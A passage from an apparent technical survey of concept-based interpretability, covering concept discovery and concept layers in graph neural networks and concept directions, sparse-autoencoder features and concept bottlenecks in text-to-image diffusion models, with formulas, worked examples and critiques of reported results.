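After one round of message passing, the roof node looks the same as the bottom nodes. Two rounds separate the three roles, but they also separate the left and right sides of the attached house. GCExplainer also found different concepts for nodes on the side near the attaching edge and nodes on the far side, so separating the four classes takes more than four clusters.

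Magister and colleagues scored the clusters in two ways. *Completeness* is the accuracy of a decision tree given only a node's cluster. It omits the correction for guessing in the earlier formula. *Purity* is the average number of edits needed to turn one drawing of a concept into another, so 0 is best. On BA-Shapes, completeness was 0.964 with ten clusters, close to the network's own accuracy of 0.956, and 0.810 with five.

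Purity is harder to interpret because it depends on how large a neighbourhood the user draws. With two-step neighbourhoods, the five coarse clusters scored 1.0 and the ten better clusters scored 3.4, even though a lower score is supposed to mean a purer cluster. A good purity score therefore doesn't show that a cluster captures a single role.

On Mutagenicity, a dataset of 4,337 real molecules, completeness was only 0.713, compared with the network's accuracy of 0.869. If guessing is right half the time, the clusters recover about 58% of the network's improvement over guessing.

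### Concept layers trained with the network

GCExplainer is post-hoc, so nothing makes the network use the clusters. Magister, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Encoding Concepts in Graph Neural Networks*, built the clustering into the network. Their concept layer applies a softmax to each node's vector $h$ and divides the result by its largest entry:

$$\tilde q=\mathrm{softmax}(h),\qquad q=\frac{\tilde q}{\max_u \tilde q_u+\epsilon}.$$

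Rounding $q$ gives a code of zeros and ones, and nodes with the same code belong to the same concept. For $h=(2.2,\,1.8)$, the softmax gives 0.60 and 0.40, the division gives 1.00 and 0.67, and the code is (1, 1). The paper's example omits the division, which gives (1, 0). A vector with $m$ entries allows nearly $2^m$ codes, so the user no longer has to fix the number of concepts. Unlike Koh and colleagues' concept bottleneck, the layer needs no concept labels.

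A small classifier then predicts the class from $q$ and yields short logical rules. One rule for BA-Shapes classifies a node as "middle" if it is a middle node on either the near or the far side of the attaching edge. On the synthetic datasets, the rules were at least 90% accurate, and the networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones. Users can correct a node's code by hand, which raised accuracy on BA-Shapes to 100%. But the classifier receives the exact values of $q$ rather than the rounded codes, so concept leakage is possible.

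### Rules for neurons and for classes

A cluster still needs someone to look at the drawings and say what they have in common. Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, instead searched for logical rules that describe when a single neuron is active. They started from simple properties, such as "is a nitrogen atom", "is next to a carbon" or a certain number of neighbours, and combined them with *and*, *or* and *not*. If a rule selects the nodes $C$ and the neuron is active on the nodes $A$ with strengths $a_i$, the rule's score is

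$$\frac{|C\cap A|}{|C\cup A|}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i\in C}a_i}{\sum_i a_i}.$$

Suppose a rule selects the three atoms of a nitro group. The neuron is active on these atoms with strengths 4, 3 and 3, and on one ring carbon with strength 2. The score is 3/4 × 10/12 = 0.63.

On MUTAG, the smaller set of mutagenic and harmless molecules, Xuanyuan and colleagues found neurons for carbon rings and at least three for nitro groups. Because several neurons can detect the same structure, deleting one is a poor test of its importance. The most important neurons typically scored only about 0.5, so the rules describe them only roughly. Longer training made neurons harder to describe, even when it did not improve accuracy. On MUTAG, a network trained for 100 rounds was as accurate as one trained for 400 and much easier to interpret.

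A network may also combine several motifs. GLGExplainer, introduced by Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2022), in *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*, looks for a formula that describes a whole class:

1. An existing explanation method marks the important edges in every graph, which leaves one or more separate pieces.
2. A second graph network turns each piece into a vector and assigns it to the nearest of a few learned cluster centres.
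3. A logic network receives the list of clusters present in a graph and learns to imitate the original network's prediction.

In one test, a graph belonged to class 1 if it contained exactly two of three motifs (house, grid and wheel). The extracted formulas classified 98% of the graphs correctly. The true rule needs only three clauses, but the formula for class 1 had nine. One of those clauses consisted of a single cluster, although no single motif puts a graph in class 1. On the Mutagenicity dataset, accuracy was 83%. The method records only whether a cluster is present, so its formulas can't count motifs, and they can't include anything the first step missed.

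### What pooling hides

To classify a whole graph, a network has to pool the node vectors into one, and this can erase the concepts. In the synthetic Grid-House dataset, graphs have 123 nodes on average and a grid has nine, so even a concept that marks exactly the grid's nodes averages only 0.07 over the graph. Different graphs can also end up with the same pooled vector. For example, two nodes with concept vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same average as two nodes that both have (0.5, 0.5). *SHARCS* (2023) gives an example in which graphs with different node concepts receive the same graph concept.

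Magister, Norcliffe and colleagues (2026), in *Subgraph Concept Networks*, therefore divide the graph into parts before pooling:

1. A graph network computes node concepts as in the earlier concept layer.
2. A softmax distributes each node over $K$ subgraphs. The network weakens edges between nodes in different subgraphs. For example, an edge keeps 74% of its weight if its ends have shares of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), but only 18% for (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9).
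3. A separate graph network processes each subgraph, and a weighted average turns its nodes into a subgraph concept.
4. A small network gives every subgraph an importance score between 0 and 1. These $K$ scores form the graph concept, from which the final layer predicts the class.

Extra losses encourage clear assignments, connected subgraphs, the use of all $K$ subgraphs, and the same division in every graph. The table compares this design with a concept network that uses average pooling. The last two columns give completeness for the subgraph concepts alone and with the importance scores. All figures are percentages.

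| Dataset | Accuracy, average pooling | Accuracy, subgraph concepts | Completeness, concepts | Completeness, with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 98.6 | 99.4 | 61.6 | 97.6 |
| Grid-House | 80.4 | 89.5 | 57.4 | 82.3 |
| Coloured houses | 99.6 | 99.6 | 50.4 | 98.3 |
| Mutagenicity | 78.8 | 80.5 | 56.6 | 76.7 |
| Reddit threads | 90.5 | 91.2 | 59.4 | 88.6 |

Accuracy improved most on Grid-House, where the class depends on whether a graph contains one motif or both, though GIP, a prototype method, reached 100%. All five tasks have two classes, so the completeness scores mean that the subgraph concepts alone predict little better than guessing. Most of the information is in the importance scores, which resembles concept leakage.

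"Importance" is also a misleading name. In one graph with coloured houses, the green house that determined the class had the lowest score, 0.03, because training doesn't require important subgraphs to score high. As in PGIB, the subgraphs are also not isolated, because message passing has already mixed information from outside nodes into their node vectors.

### Message passing on concepts

All these designs explain the vectors that message passing produces, but not the messages. The Concept Graph Convolution of Magister and Liò (2026) computes concepts in every round. Each node $i$ has an ordinary vector $u_i$ and a concept vector $q_i$, and the layer mixes them before sending messages:

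$$h_i=(1-\eta)\,u_iW+\eta\,q_iW,\qquad w_{ij}=(1-\gamma)\frac{A_{ij}}{\sqrt{d_id_j}}+\gamma\,\alpha_{ij},$$

$$z_j=\sum_{i\in N(j)\cup\{j\}}w_{ij}h_i+b .$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ of a message combines the graph's structure ($A_{ij}$ is 1 for linked nodes, and $d_i$ is the number of links) with the attention $\alpha_{ij}$ between the two nodes' concepts. The normalised softmax then turns $z_j$ into the node's next concept vector. A pure version drops $u_i$, so only concepts pass from one round to the next.

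On most of the 11 datasets, both versions were at least as accurate as a GCN with a concept layer added. The standard version reached 97.7% on trees with attached rings, compared with 84.6% for the GCN, and 87.6% on Reddit threads, compared with 73.0%. All the networks did poorly on Grid-House, where the GCN led with 63.0%. On BA-Shapes, the pure version had an accuracy of 98.7% but a completeness of 84.6%, so the rounded codes leave out some information the network uses.

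Magister and Liò trace how the concept "bottom of a house" arises in the second round. The node's attention weights were 0.48 and 0.34 for its two neighbours in the house and 0.18 for its background neighbour. These weights look sensible, but all three neighbours had the same concept code, so the differences must come from exact values that the code doesn't show. Attention also had little effect here because $\gamma$ was only 0.10.

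Training encouraged a $\gamma$ of 0.8, but the learned values stayed below 0.4 in most layers on four of the five node-classification datasets, probably because nodes in most of these datasets start with identical features. Attention weights add up to one, so averaging identical neighbours gives the same vector for every node, and only the structural weights can distinguish the nodes.

### A concept bottleneck for graphs

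*Revealing Combinatorial Reasoning of GNNs via Graph Concept Bottleneck Layer* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also fixes the concepts before training. Its concepts are neighbourhood patterns, each describing a node's type, its neighbours' types, their neighbours' types and so on. For each of the network's four layers, the method keeps the 64 patterns whose frequencies are most informative about the class. A graph's score for a pattern is the pattern's count in that graph divided by the Euclidean length of the vector of all counts, so counts of 3, 4 and 0 give scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 0. The graph network learns to predict these scores, and a sparse linear layer uses the predicted scores to classify the graph.

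The patterns can distinguish only the graphs that message passing can distinguish. For example, decalin and bicyclopentyl contain the same patterns, so the patterns can't be used to tell these molecules apart, and neither can an ordinary graph network.

A second version, GCBM-E, computes the scores from pattern embeddings learned by a small language model. The table compares its accuracy (%) with that of ProtGNN, PGIB, GIN and GRDL, a recent graph network stronger than GIN. The figure after ± is the standard deviation over ten rounds of cross-validation, each with a different tenth of the data held out for testing.

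| Dataset | ProtGNN | PGIB | GIN | GRDL | GCBM-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 77.6 ± 4.7 | 76.6 ± 6.8 | 89.4 ± 5.6 | 92.1 ± 5.9 | 93.6 ± 4.0 |
| DHFR (molecules) | 70.8 ± 2.3 | 77.4 ± 4.1 | 82.6 ± 2.6 | 85.1 ± 2.3 | 86.1 ± 3.2 |
| PROTEINS | 74.3 ± 2.6 | 74.7 ± 3.1 | 76.2 ± 2.8 | 82.6 ± 1.2 | 76.8 ± 2.7 |
| IMDB-B (film casts) | 58.3 ± 7.3 | 57.0 ± 2.9 | 64.3 ± 3.1 | 74.8 ± 2.0 | 75.4 ± 4.3 |
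| COLLAB (researchers) | 69.3 ± 8.6 | 73.2 ± 4.9 | 79.3 ± 1.7 | 79.8 ± 0.9 | 82.8 ± 1.4 |

GCBM-E beats both prototype networks on every dataset, but on most datasets its lead over GRDL is smaller than the spread in the results. The prototype networks may be capable of better results, because Niu and colleagues searched for good settings for their own method but ran the others with default settings. PGIB scored 76.6% on MUTAG, about nine points below the figure in the paper that introduced PGIB.

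The accuracy is weak evidence about the quality of the concepts, because it fell by only 0.1 to 1.1 points on four datasets when Niu and colleagues replaced the selected patterns with random ones. The graph bottleneck has 256 scores, as many as the network's four layers of 64 values have in total, so it doesn't have to discard any information. This may also explain why random concepts were enough for accurate image bottlenecks.

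Niu and colleagues also tested whether the concepts match the parts of molecules that annotators had marked as decisive. Their method scored 91.2 out of 100 on solubility, compared with 65.0 for PGIB and 56.2 for ProtGNN. But they chose the two patterns most informative about the class in the data and located them in each molecule, both without using the trained network, so the result shows that the patterns are chemically relevant but doesn't show that the network relies on them.

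Editing the final layer gives some evidence about the network itself. Changing the weights of two concepts together in DHFR corrected 15 predictions and caused 8 new errors, which raised accuracy from 86.1% to 87.0%. Changing them separately corrected 11 and 8 predictions, or 19 in total. Niu and colleagues nevertheless report that the joint edit made more corrections than the separate edits combined, and they take this as a sign that the concepts work together.

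### Requesting graphs by concept

Concepts can also guide the design of new graphs. *Generating Graphs for a Reason* (Teufel, Binz and Friederich, 2026) takes its concepts from MEGAN, a graph network that predicts a property and marks the nodes and edges that raise or lower it. Clustering the marked substructures gives a list of concepts. A user can then request a molecule that reaches a certain property value through a certain concept.

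The generator starts from a graph with random nodes and edges and restores a plausible one step by step. Teufel and colleagues keep it frozen and train two small add-on networks, called adapters, one for the property and one for the concept. If $p$ is the generator's prediction and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the predictions with each adapter active, the combination is

$$\log q=\log p+w_1(\log p_1-\log p)+w_2(\log p_2-\log p)$$

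up to rescaling. Suppose the generator gives an edge a probability of 0.2, and the adapters raise it to 0.4 and 0.3. With both weights at 1, the combined probability is 0.53. A further procedure generates 16 candidates in parallel and repeatedly replaces the unpromising ones with copies of the better ones.

On synthetic graphs with known motifs, 4% of the generator's unguided outputs met both conditions. The adapters raised this to 28%, and adding the selection procedure raised it to 54%. For molecules with a requested solubility-related value, the full method reached 68%, but only about 36% of its outputs were distinct.

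MEGAN is used both to guide the selection and to check whether a finished graph contains the concept, so some matches may result from its errors. The property values don't have this problem, because Teufel and colleagues computed them independently in both tests. They had no independent check for mutagenicity, where MEGAN's accuracy was only 76%. They also found that MEGAN's concepts differ slightly between training runs.

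### Missing ground truth and missing names

The strongest evidence for graph concepts comes from motifs, such as houses and grids, that researchers added to the graphs. On the Mutagenicity dataset, researchers mostly check whether a method finds nitro groups and carbon rings, which chemists already associate with mutations. This check can confirm known concepts but can't show whether an unfamiliar one is a discovery or an error. Magister, Barbiero and colleagues found rare motifs in Mutagenicity and Reddit threads but lacked the expert knowledge to judge them.

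Chemistry has names for many substructures, so Niu and colleagues could identify two of their patterns as parts of purine and pteridine rings, which occur in known drugs. There are few such terms for networks of people, so Azzolin and colleagues had to label each piece in a network of hospital contacts by who took part, such as "nurse and patient".

In IMDB-B, where the graphs show which actors appeared together, Xuanyuan and colleagues found one neuron that responds to actors with at most seven links, which was evidence for action films, and another that responds to actors with at most five, which was evidence for romances. These rules describe the neurons almost perfectly, but a film expert wouldn't recognise either as a familiar concept. Xuanyuan and colleagues count a concept as interpretable if a person can use its description to identify which nodes of a new graph belong to it. "At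 most seven links" meets this standard even though the concept has no name, but it doesn't explain why the number of links should distinguish the two genres.

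## What counts as a concept inside a trained diffusion model?

A diffusion model has no class score to test a concept against, and a direction in its activations that matters at one denoising step may have no effect at another. Most researchers therefore identify concepts by editing. They add a direction to the activations, generate the picture again from the same starting noise, and check whether the intended property changed.

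### Directions in the bottleneck

Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, found such directions in the bottleneck of the U-Net, the layer where its grid is coarsest. They call the activations there h-space. They used a deterministic form of denoising that adds no fresh noise, in which each step has two parts:

$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;P_t(\hat\eta)+D_t(\hat\eta),\qquad P_t(\hat\eta)=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\eta}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}},\qquad D_t(\hat\eta)=\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat\eta .$$

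Here $\hat\eta$ is the noise that the network predicts, $P_t$ is its current estimate of the finished picture, and $D_t$ puts back the noise that should remain for the next step. If an edit changes $\hat\eta$ in both parts, the changes nearly cancel. Suppose that $\bar\alpha$ rises from 0.500 to 0.505 and the predicted noise at one pixel increases by 1. The first part then changes by −0.711 and the second by +0.704, which leaves −0.007. Kwon and colleagues therefore edit only the first part:

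$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;P_t\big(\hat\eta(x_t\,|\,\Delta h_t)\big)+D_t\big(\hat\eta(x_t)\big),$$

where $\hat\eta(x_t\,|\,\Delta h_t)$ is the prediction after adding $\Delta h_t$ to the bottleneck. The cancellation argument covers a single step, and small changes can add up over hundreds of steps. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, edited both parts and still changed the pictures, though less strongly.

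Kwon and colleagues find the shift for "smiling" by training a small network to produce $\Delta h_t$ while keeping the generator frozen. They use CLIP to train the network so that the edited picture differs from the original in the same way that the text "smiling face" differs from "face". They apply the shift only in the early steps, until $P_t$ shows nearly all the visible features of the final picture.

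A shift that makes one face smile also makes other faces smile. Scaling the shift changes the strength of the smile, and adding the shifts for "young" and "sad" produces both changes. For properties common in the training data, a single shift averaged over 20 images and all the edited steps works almost as well as separate shifts. In a study, 80 participants preferred these edits to those of DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole generator, in 94.9% of comparisons for ordinary facial attributes and 63.1% for changes foreign to the training data, such as a Pixar look. The edits seldom affect the overall style or objects at the edge of the scene.

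Haas and colleagues found directions without CLIP by generating many faces, recording the bottleneck activations at every step, and computing the principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Shifting the activations along several of these directions changed pose, age, gender or smile. Random shifts of the same size barely changed the picture, and larger ones ruined it. When they swapped the bottleneck activations of two pictures at every step and kept the noise fixed, features such as gender switched places but the backgrounds stayed. The bottleneck therefore doesn't determine the whole picture. A U-Net also has skip connections, which pass information directly from its shrinking half to its enlarging half.

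The method is still used as a baseline for editing, for example in *CASL* (2026). *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) reports that bottleneck activations for different artists form separate clusters at all four noise levels it shows. The bottleneck therefore contains information about style, even though Kwon and colleagues' edits seldom changed style.

### Recording and injecting sparse features

A sparse autoencoder can yield thousands of directions, compared with the few strong ones from principal components. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, a text-to-image model that needs only one to four denoising steps. For four of the 11 blocks in which the image attends to the prompt, they recorded the block's output minus its input, which is what the block adds to the activations. With 1.5 million prompts and a 16 × 16 grid, this gave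 384 million vectors per block. The main autoencoders have 5,120 features each.

To inject feature $\rho$, with direction $f_\rho$, they change the block's update $\Delta D_{ij}$ at grid position $(i,j)$ to

$$\Delta D'_{ij}=\Delta D_{ij}+A_{ij}f_\rho ,$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the chosen strength, which is zero outside the region that the user wants to edit. Many text-to-image models complicate this because they run the network twice per step, with and without the prompt, and exaggerate the difference between the two predictions. A feature added to both runs partly cancels out, so Surkov and colleagues add it to the run with the prompt and subtract it from the other.

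Surkov and colleagues' benchmark, RIEBench, transfers features between two pictures. For example, the model draws a pig and a bunny from the same noise, using prompts that differ only in the animal's name, and a segmentation model locates the animals. The researchers then generate the bunny again, subtracting some of its features and adding some of the pig's. A good transfer brings the picture closer to the pig prompt, as measured by CLIP, without changing it much overall. They found that sparse features allowed finer control than individual neurons or whole activation vectors. One block worked best for adding, removing or changing objects, and another for colours, backgrounds and style.

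Features also need names. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) name features by matching them to objects in pictures. They avoid having a language model summarise the pictures that activate a feature, because such models miscount objects and invent details. Instead, they generated pictures from 40,000 prompts and had vision models find and outline the objects. A feature is labelled "dog" if the area where it is active and the area inside a dog's outline overlap in more than half of the total area they cover. This works for objects but not for styles, which have no outline, so they chose the style features partly by looking at example pictures. Some features had no meaning and responded only to a corner or edge of the picture. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that these are artefacts that the autoencoder uses to reduce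 its error when it can't find enough meaningful features.

### Early, middle and late steps

Tinaz and colleagues trained separate autoencoders for the first step, the middle and the end of a 50-step run of Stable Diffusion 1.4. At the first step, when the model's estimate of the finished picture showed nothing recognisable, the autoencoders' features already indicated roughly where objects would appear. In the bottleneck, the overlap between predicted and actual object areas was about 0.26 of their combined area. By the middle of the process, the predictions had nearly stopped improving.

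They then tested what an edit could still change. To confine an object to one quarter of the picture, they used

$$\tilde\Delta_{ij}=\begin{cases}\Delta_{ij}+\beta\sum_{c}f_c & \text{inside the quarter,}\\ \Delta_{ij}-\sum_{c}f_c & \text{elsewhere,}\end{cases}$$

where $c$ runs over the object's features and $\beta$ is the strength, which they adjust to the activations at each position. They edit the original activations because the autoencoder reconstructs them poorly, capturing only 50% to 63% of the variance in the bottleneck. The subtraction has the same size whether or not a feature was active, so it doesn't exactly switch the object off elsewhere.

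To change the style, they added one feature everywhere, such as one for a cartoon look. The table gives results for ten objects in four quarters of the picture, and for three styles on 1,000 prompts. A style edit counts as successful if it raises the picture's CLIP similarity to the style by any amount. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look and is 0 for identical ones.

| Steps edited | Object in the right quarter (%) | Style edit successful (%) | Gain in style similarity | Change in picture (LPIPS) |
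|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80 | 69 | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35 | 93 | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Late | 23 | 78 | 0.006 | 0.114 |

Guessing would place the object correctly 25% of the time. Layout can be changed early in generation but is largely fixed by the middle, when an attempt to move a book instead turned a teacup into a second book. Style edits worked best in the middle. Early ones mostly rearranged the scene, and late ones changed only fine texture.

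The stages differ in more than time, however. The layout edits used a strength of 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end, and the late stage was half as long as the others. A stronger edit in the middle might have moved more objects, although even a strength of 400 distorted the pictures. The style features also differed. Tinaz and colleagues chose them for the middle stage, then picked the features with the most similar object labels from the other two dictionaries, so some early failures may come from poor matches. Finally, the style results weren't compared with edits in random directions, which might also raise the similarity about half of the time.

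Kwon and colleagues' finding that one shift works at every step doesn't necessarily conflict with this time course. They averaged only over the early steps they edited, so their result doesn't show that a direction keeps its effect until the end.

### One dictionary for all steps

Separate dictionaries make it hard to follow a concept across steps, because a feature in one has no fixed counterpart in another. Results from Surkov and colleagues suggest that separate dictionaries may be unnecessary. Their dictionaries, trained only on one-step generation, still explained much of the variance when SDXL Turbo used four steps and when the original SDXL model used 20. The features active at neighbouring steps also overlapped strongly.

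This result is compatible with the one by Tinaz and colleagues, because a shared dictionary can describe the activations at every step even if a feature has different effects at different steps. Other methods train on many steps from the start. SAeUron, which removes unwanted concepts from generated images, uses one autoencoder for all steps. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two designs that include time explicitly: TIDE, a time-aware autoencoder for diffusion transformers, and residualized temporal autoencoders, which learn from the whole sequence of a U-Net's activations.

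### Concept maps in diffusion transformers

Newer image generators such as Flux replace the U-Net with a transformer, which has no bottleneck. In many of its layers, image patches and prompt tokens attend to one another. Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, use these layers to show where a concept is in a picture, without any training:

1. The user lists simple concepts, such as "dragon" and "sky", and the model's text encoder turns each into a token.
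2. In every layer, the concept tokens attend to the image patches and to each other, using the weights the network already has for prompt tokens.
3. The image patches and the prompt ignore the concept tokens, so the picture stays the same.
4. The map compares the attention outputs of the patches, $o_x$, with those of the concepts, $o_c$:

$$\phi(o_x,o_c)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(o_x o_c^{\top}\big).$$

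The softmax divides each patch among the concepts, so one concept's share depends on the scores of the others. If a patch scores 2 for "dragon" and 0 for "sky", "dragon" gets 88% of the patch. If the user adds "lizard" and it also scores 2, the share for "dragon" drops to 47%, although the picture and the network are the same.

Helbling and colleagues added noise to real photographs, then compared the maps with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. The table gives the average overlap between map and outline as a percentage of their combined area. For the first two columns, they gave the method the identity of the object in each photograph. A dash means they did not run that comparison.

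| Method | ImageNet, one object | PascalVOC, one class | PascalVOC, several classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout on CLIP | 55.4 | 51.3 | – |
| DINO attention | 69.4 | 64.3 | – |
| DAAM, on the SDXL U-Net | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
| Ordinary attention between Flux's prompt and image | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
| ConceptAttention on Flux | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |

The ImageNet score fell from 71.0 to 62.0 when the concept tokens could not attend to each other, and to 34.9 when they could not attend to the image. The maps were best at a medium noise level, about halfway through the diffusion process. This fits the finding that layout is mostly settled by then, although the result for the maps comes from a different model and from photographs with added noise.

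These maps show that Flux's activations separate objects well. The concept tokens can't affect the picture, so the maps don't show whether Flux uses the concept when it generates the picture.

### Dictionaries for diffusion transformers

Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, trained sparse autoencoders on a 12-billion-parameter Flux model, mostly at a layer halfway through the network and on pictures generated in one step. At first, more than 99% of the features were dead, because a few dozen directions contained most of the variance in the activations and the autoencoder could reduce its error by describing only those. After they rescaled the activations so that every principal direction had the same variance, fewer than 30% were dead.

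Shabalin and colleagues also tried ITDA, which builds its dictionary from actual activation vectors, adding a vector when the existing dictionary reconstructs it badly. Each entry therefore comes from a real patch, much like a prototype after projection. A language model named the features and then judged whether new pictures matched the names. The two kinds of dictionary scored about equally, and both usually did better than the network's neurons. The autoencoder's features tended to show objects such as hats and faces, while ITDA's showed colours and textures, a difference the scores did not reflect.

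Steering worked only if the prompt was already related to the feature. An "anime" feature changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Steering at all seven steps caused visible artefacts, so Shabalin and colleagues steered only the first five. Subtracting a feature could remove only small details.

A user who wants a red dress must first find the right feature among thousands. Xu and colleagues' D-Scope searches for it with the pictures that activate each feature. It takes the 64 image patches with the highest activations, each from a different picture, and averages their SigLIP 2 embeddings, giving more weight to stronger activations. SigLIP 2 also encodes text, so D-Scope can pick the feature whose average is closest to the words "red dress". This direct search may return a feature for dresses in general. A contrastive search therefore subtracts the embedding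 of "dress" first:

$$r=\frac{t(\text{red dress})-t(\text{dress})}{\lVert t(\text{red dress})-t(\text{dress})\rVert}.$$

At every step $t$, the method adds the direction $\hat u$ of the chosen feature to the patches $p$ that show the dress:

$$h'_{t,p}=h_{t,p}+M_p\,\rho\,R(t)\,\hat u .$$

$M_p$ is 1 on the dress and 0 elsewhere, $\rho$ is the strength of the edit, and $R(t)$ is the typical size of the activations at step $t$. Including $R(t)$ keeps the edit in proportion to the activations as they grow or shrink.

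Xu and colleagues trained 150 autoencoders on two one-step generators, SANA-Sprint and Nitro, and used 15 per generator for the main steering test. They also applied the SANA-Sprint autoencoders to SANA, the multi-step model that SANA-Sprint is based on. The steering test covers 100 target concepts in ten settings each, for 1,000 cases. The table shows the gain in SigLIP 2 similarity between the edited region and the request, in thousandths. The last two columns are references that need more information than a search for one feature. One uses the difference between the activations for the original and desired pictures, and the other uses a rewritten prompt.

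| Generator | Direct search | Contrastive search | Activation difference | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 21.8 | 30.6 | 38.8 | 37.9 |
| Nitro | 17.9 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 36.4 |
| SANA | 19.8 | 28.4 | 34.8 | 39.3 |

One well-chosen feature thus achieved much of the gain from the full activation difference, and it worked in SANA even though the dictionary came from one-step generation. Contrastive edits also changed the image outside the target region, with an average LPIPS change of about 0.16 on SANA-Sprint, 0.05 on Nitro and 0.24 on SANA. Rewriting the prompt caused larger changes there (0.39, 0.29 and 0.42), but it had no mask to confine its effects to the target region.

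The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Xu and colleagues report the strength that gave the highest similarity for each case and use SigLIP 2 both to select the feature and to score the result. They don't include a random feature tested in the same way. Contrastive search does outperform direct search, which shows that the choice of feature matters.

Reconstruction quality was a poor guide to a dictionary's usefulness. One autoencoder explained 99.97% of the variance, but only 1.5% of its features were active in the recent training data, so there were few features to search.

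### Editing the prompt's encoding

Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, leave the image network alone and train the autoencoder on the text encoder. To add or remove a concept $C$, such as nudity, they encode a short description of it, $x_C$, and change the prompt's embedding $x$ to

$$x_{\text{steered}}=x+W_{\text{dec}}\big(\lambda\,\mathrm{ENC}(x_C)\big),$$

with a negative $\lambda$ for removal. On a set of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, the share of Stable Diffusion 1.4's outputs with detected nudity fell from 17.8% to 0.36%. On four sets of prompts designed to get around safety measures, the average fell from 87.1% to 4.3%. The best earlier method without changes to the model's weights reached 5.8%, and one that retrains the model reached 1.7%.

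Steering made ordinary pictures only slightly worse. FID, a measure of the distance between generated and real pictures, rose from 16.7 to 18.7, and the score for matching the prompt fell from 31.3 to 30.8. In a study with 22 participants, 44.7% of choices favoured the steered pictures and 44.9% the originals. Strong steering had side effects, such as changing the design of a bench when the user asked only for winter.

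These results are weak evidence about individual concepts. The added term is $\lambda$ times the autoencoder's reconstruction of $x_C$ without its constant part. If the reconstruction were perfect, the method would add or subtract the text embedding of "nudity" and wouldn't need a dictionary. Kim and Ghadiyaram's main comparison doesn't include that simpler method. Shabalin and colleagues also point out that a text encoder is less likely to reveal the concepts the image network uses.

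### What a successful edit proves

An edit shows that the later layers respond to a direction, but not that the network uses the direction when nobody intervenes. For example, Kwon and colleagues turned churches into factories and department stores with a generator trained on churches, and it is hard to see why that generator would need a "factory" concept to draw a church. Their training procedure searches for any shift that meets the CLIP objective, so it can find useful controls that play no part in normal generation.

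Sparse features are better candidates for concepts, because they come from activations that occur without an edit. But a feature that is active where there is a dog does not necessarily produce dogs. Xu and colleagues cite Arad and colleagues, who drew this distinction for language models, and suggest that it may explain why their own well-matched features sometimes changed the surroundings. Strong edits are also a problem because they can push the activations far outside their normal range.

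Edits that use naturally occurring activations are more convincing. Examples include the exchange of bottlenecks by Haas and colleagues, and RIEBench, whose features were active when the model generated the pig. Removing a feature would be a further test. If the network relies on a feature for hats, deleting it from an unedited generation should remove the hat, while deleting a random feature of the same strength should not. In a U-Net, even this test can miss a feature that matters, because the skip connections may supply the same information. Tinaz and colleagues expect diffusion transformers to avoid this problem, but a transformer also carries its earlier activations forward past each block.

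The early layout features have the best support so far. They indicate where an object will appear in an unedited picture, and changing them at the same stage usually moves the object. It is still uncertain whether the model depends on those features, because moving the object took a very strong edit.

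## Can an image generator be built on named concepts or prototypes?

When researchers search a trained generator for concepts, they often can't tell whether the generator relies on the ones they find. The alternative is to build named concepts into the generator, as Koh and colleagues did with a classifier. But generating a picture takes more information than choosing a class label. Ten attributes may be enough to identify a bird, but they don't specify its pose, the branch it sits on or the light. The first concept bottlenecks for generators therefore have an extra channel without named concepts, and the value of their explanations depends on what that channel carries. Researchers have also used prototypes in work on image generators, though with much weaker evidence.

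### A concept layer inside the generator

In *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* (2024), Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues added a concept layer to three kinds of generator. In a diffusion model, the layer follows the middle block of the U-Net, the coarse bottleneck where Kwon and colleagues found directions for smiles. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns noise into a picture in a single pass, the layer supplies the generator's input. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), which generates a picture by decoding a random vector, the layer is the first in the decoder.

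Let $h$ be the vector that reaches the layer. For each of $k$ named concepts, the layer computes two vectors from $h$, $w_i^+$ for "present" and $w_i^-$ for "absent", and estimates the probability $\hat c_i$ that the concept is present. It then passes on the mixture

$$w_i=\hat c_i\,w_i^{+}+(1-\hat c_i)\,w_i^{-}.$$

One more vector, $w_{k+1}$, has no name and carries the rest of the information used to draw the picture. The user sets a concept by overwriting its probability. Suppose "smiling" has the vectors (2, 0) and (0, 1) and a probability of 0.1. The layer passes on (0.2, 0.9). If the user sets the probability to 1, the layer passes on (2, 0), and the later layers should draw a smile.

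Training minimises $L_{\text{task}}+\alpha L_{\text{con}}+\beta L_{\text{orth}}$. The first term is the generator's usual loss, and the second compares the probabilities with concept labels. The third, for one picture, is

$$L_{\text{orth}}=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big|\cos(w_i,\,w_{k+1})\big| .$$

It pushes the unnamed vector to be perpendicular to every named one, so that the unnamed channel does not repeat the named concepts. In a test with faces, labeling about 20% of the training pictures gave the same control as labeling all of them.

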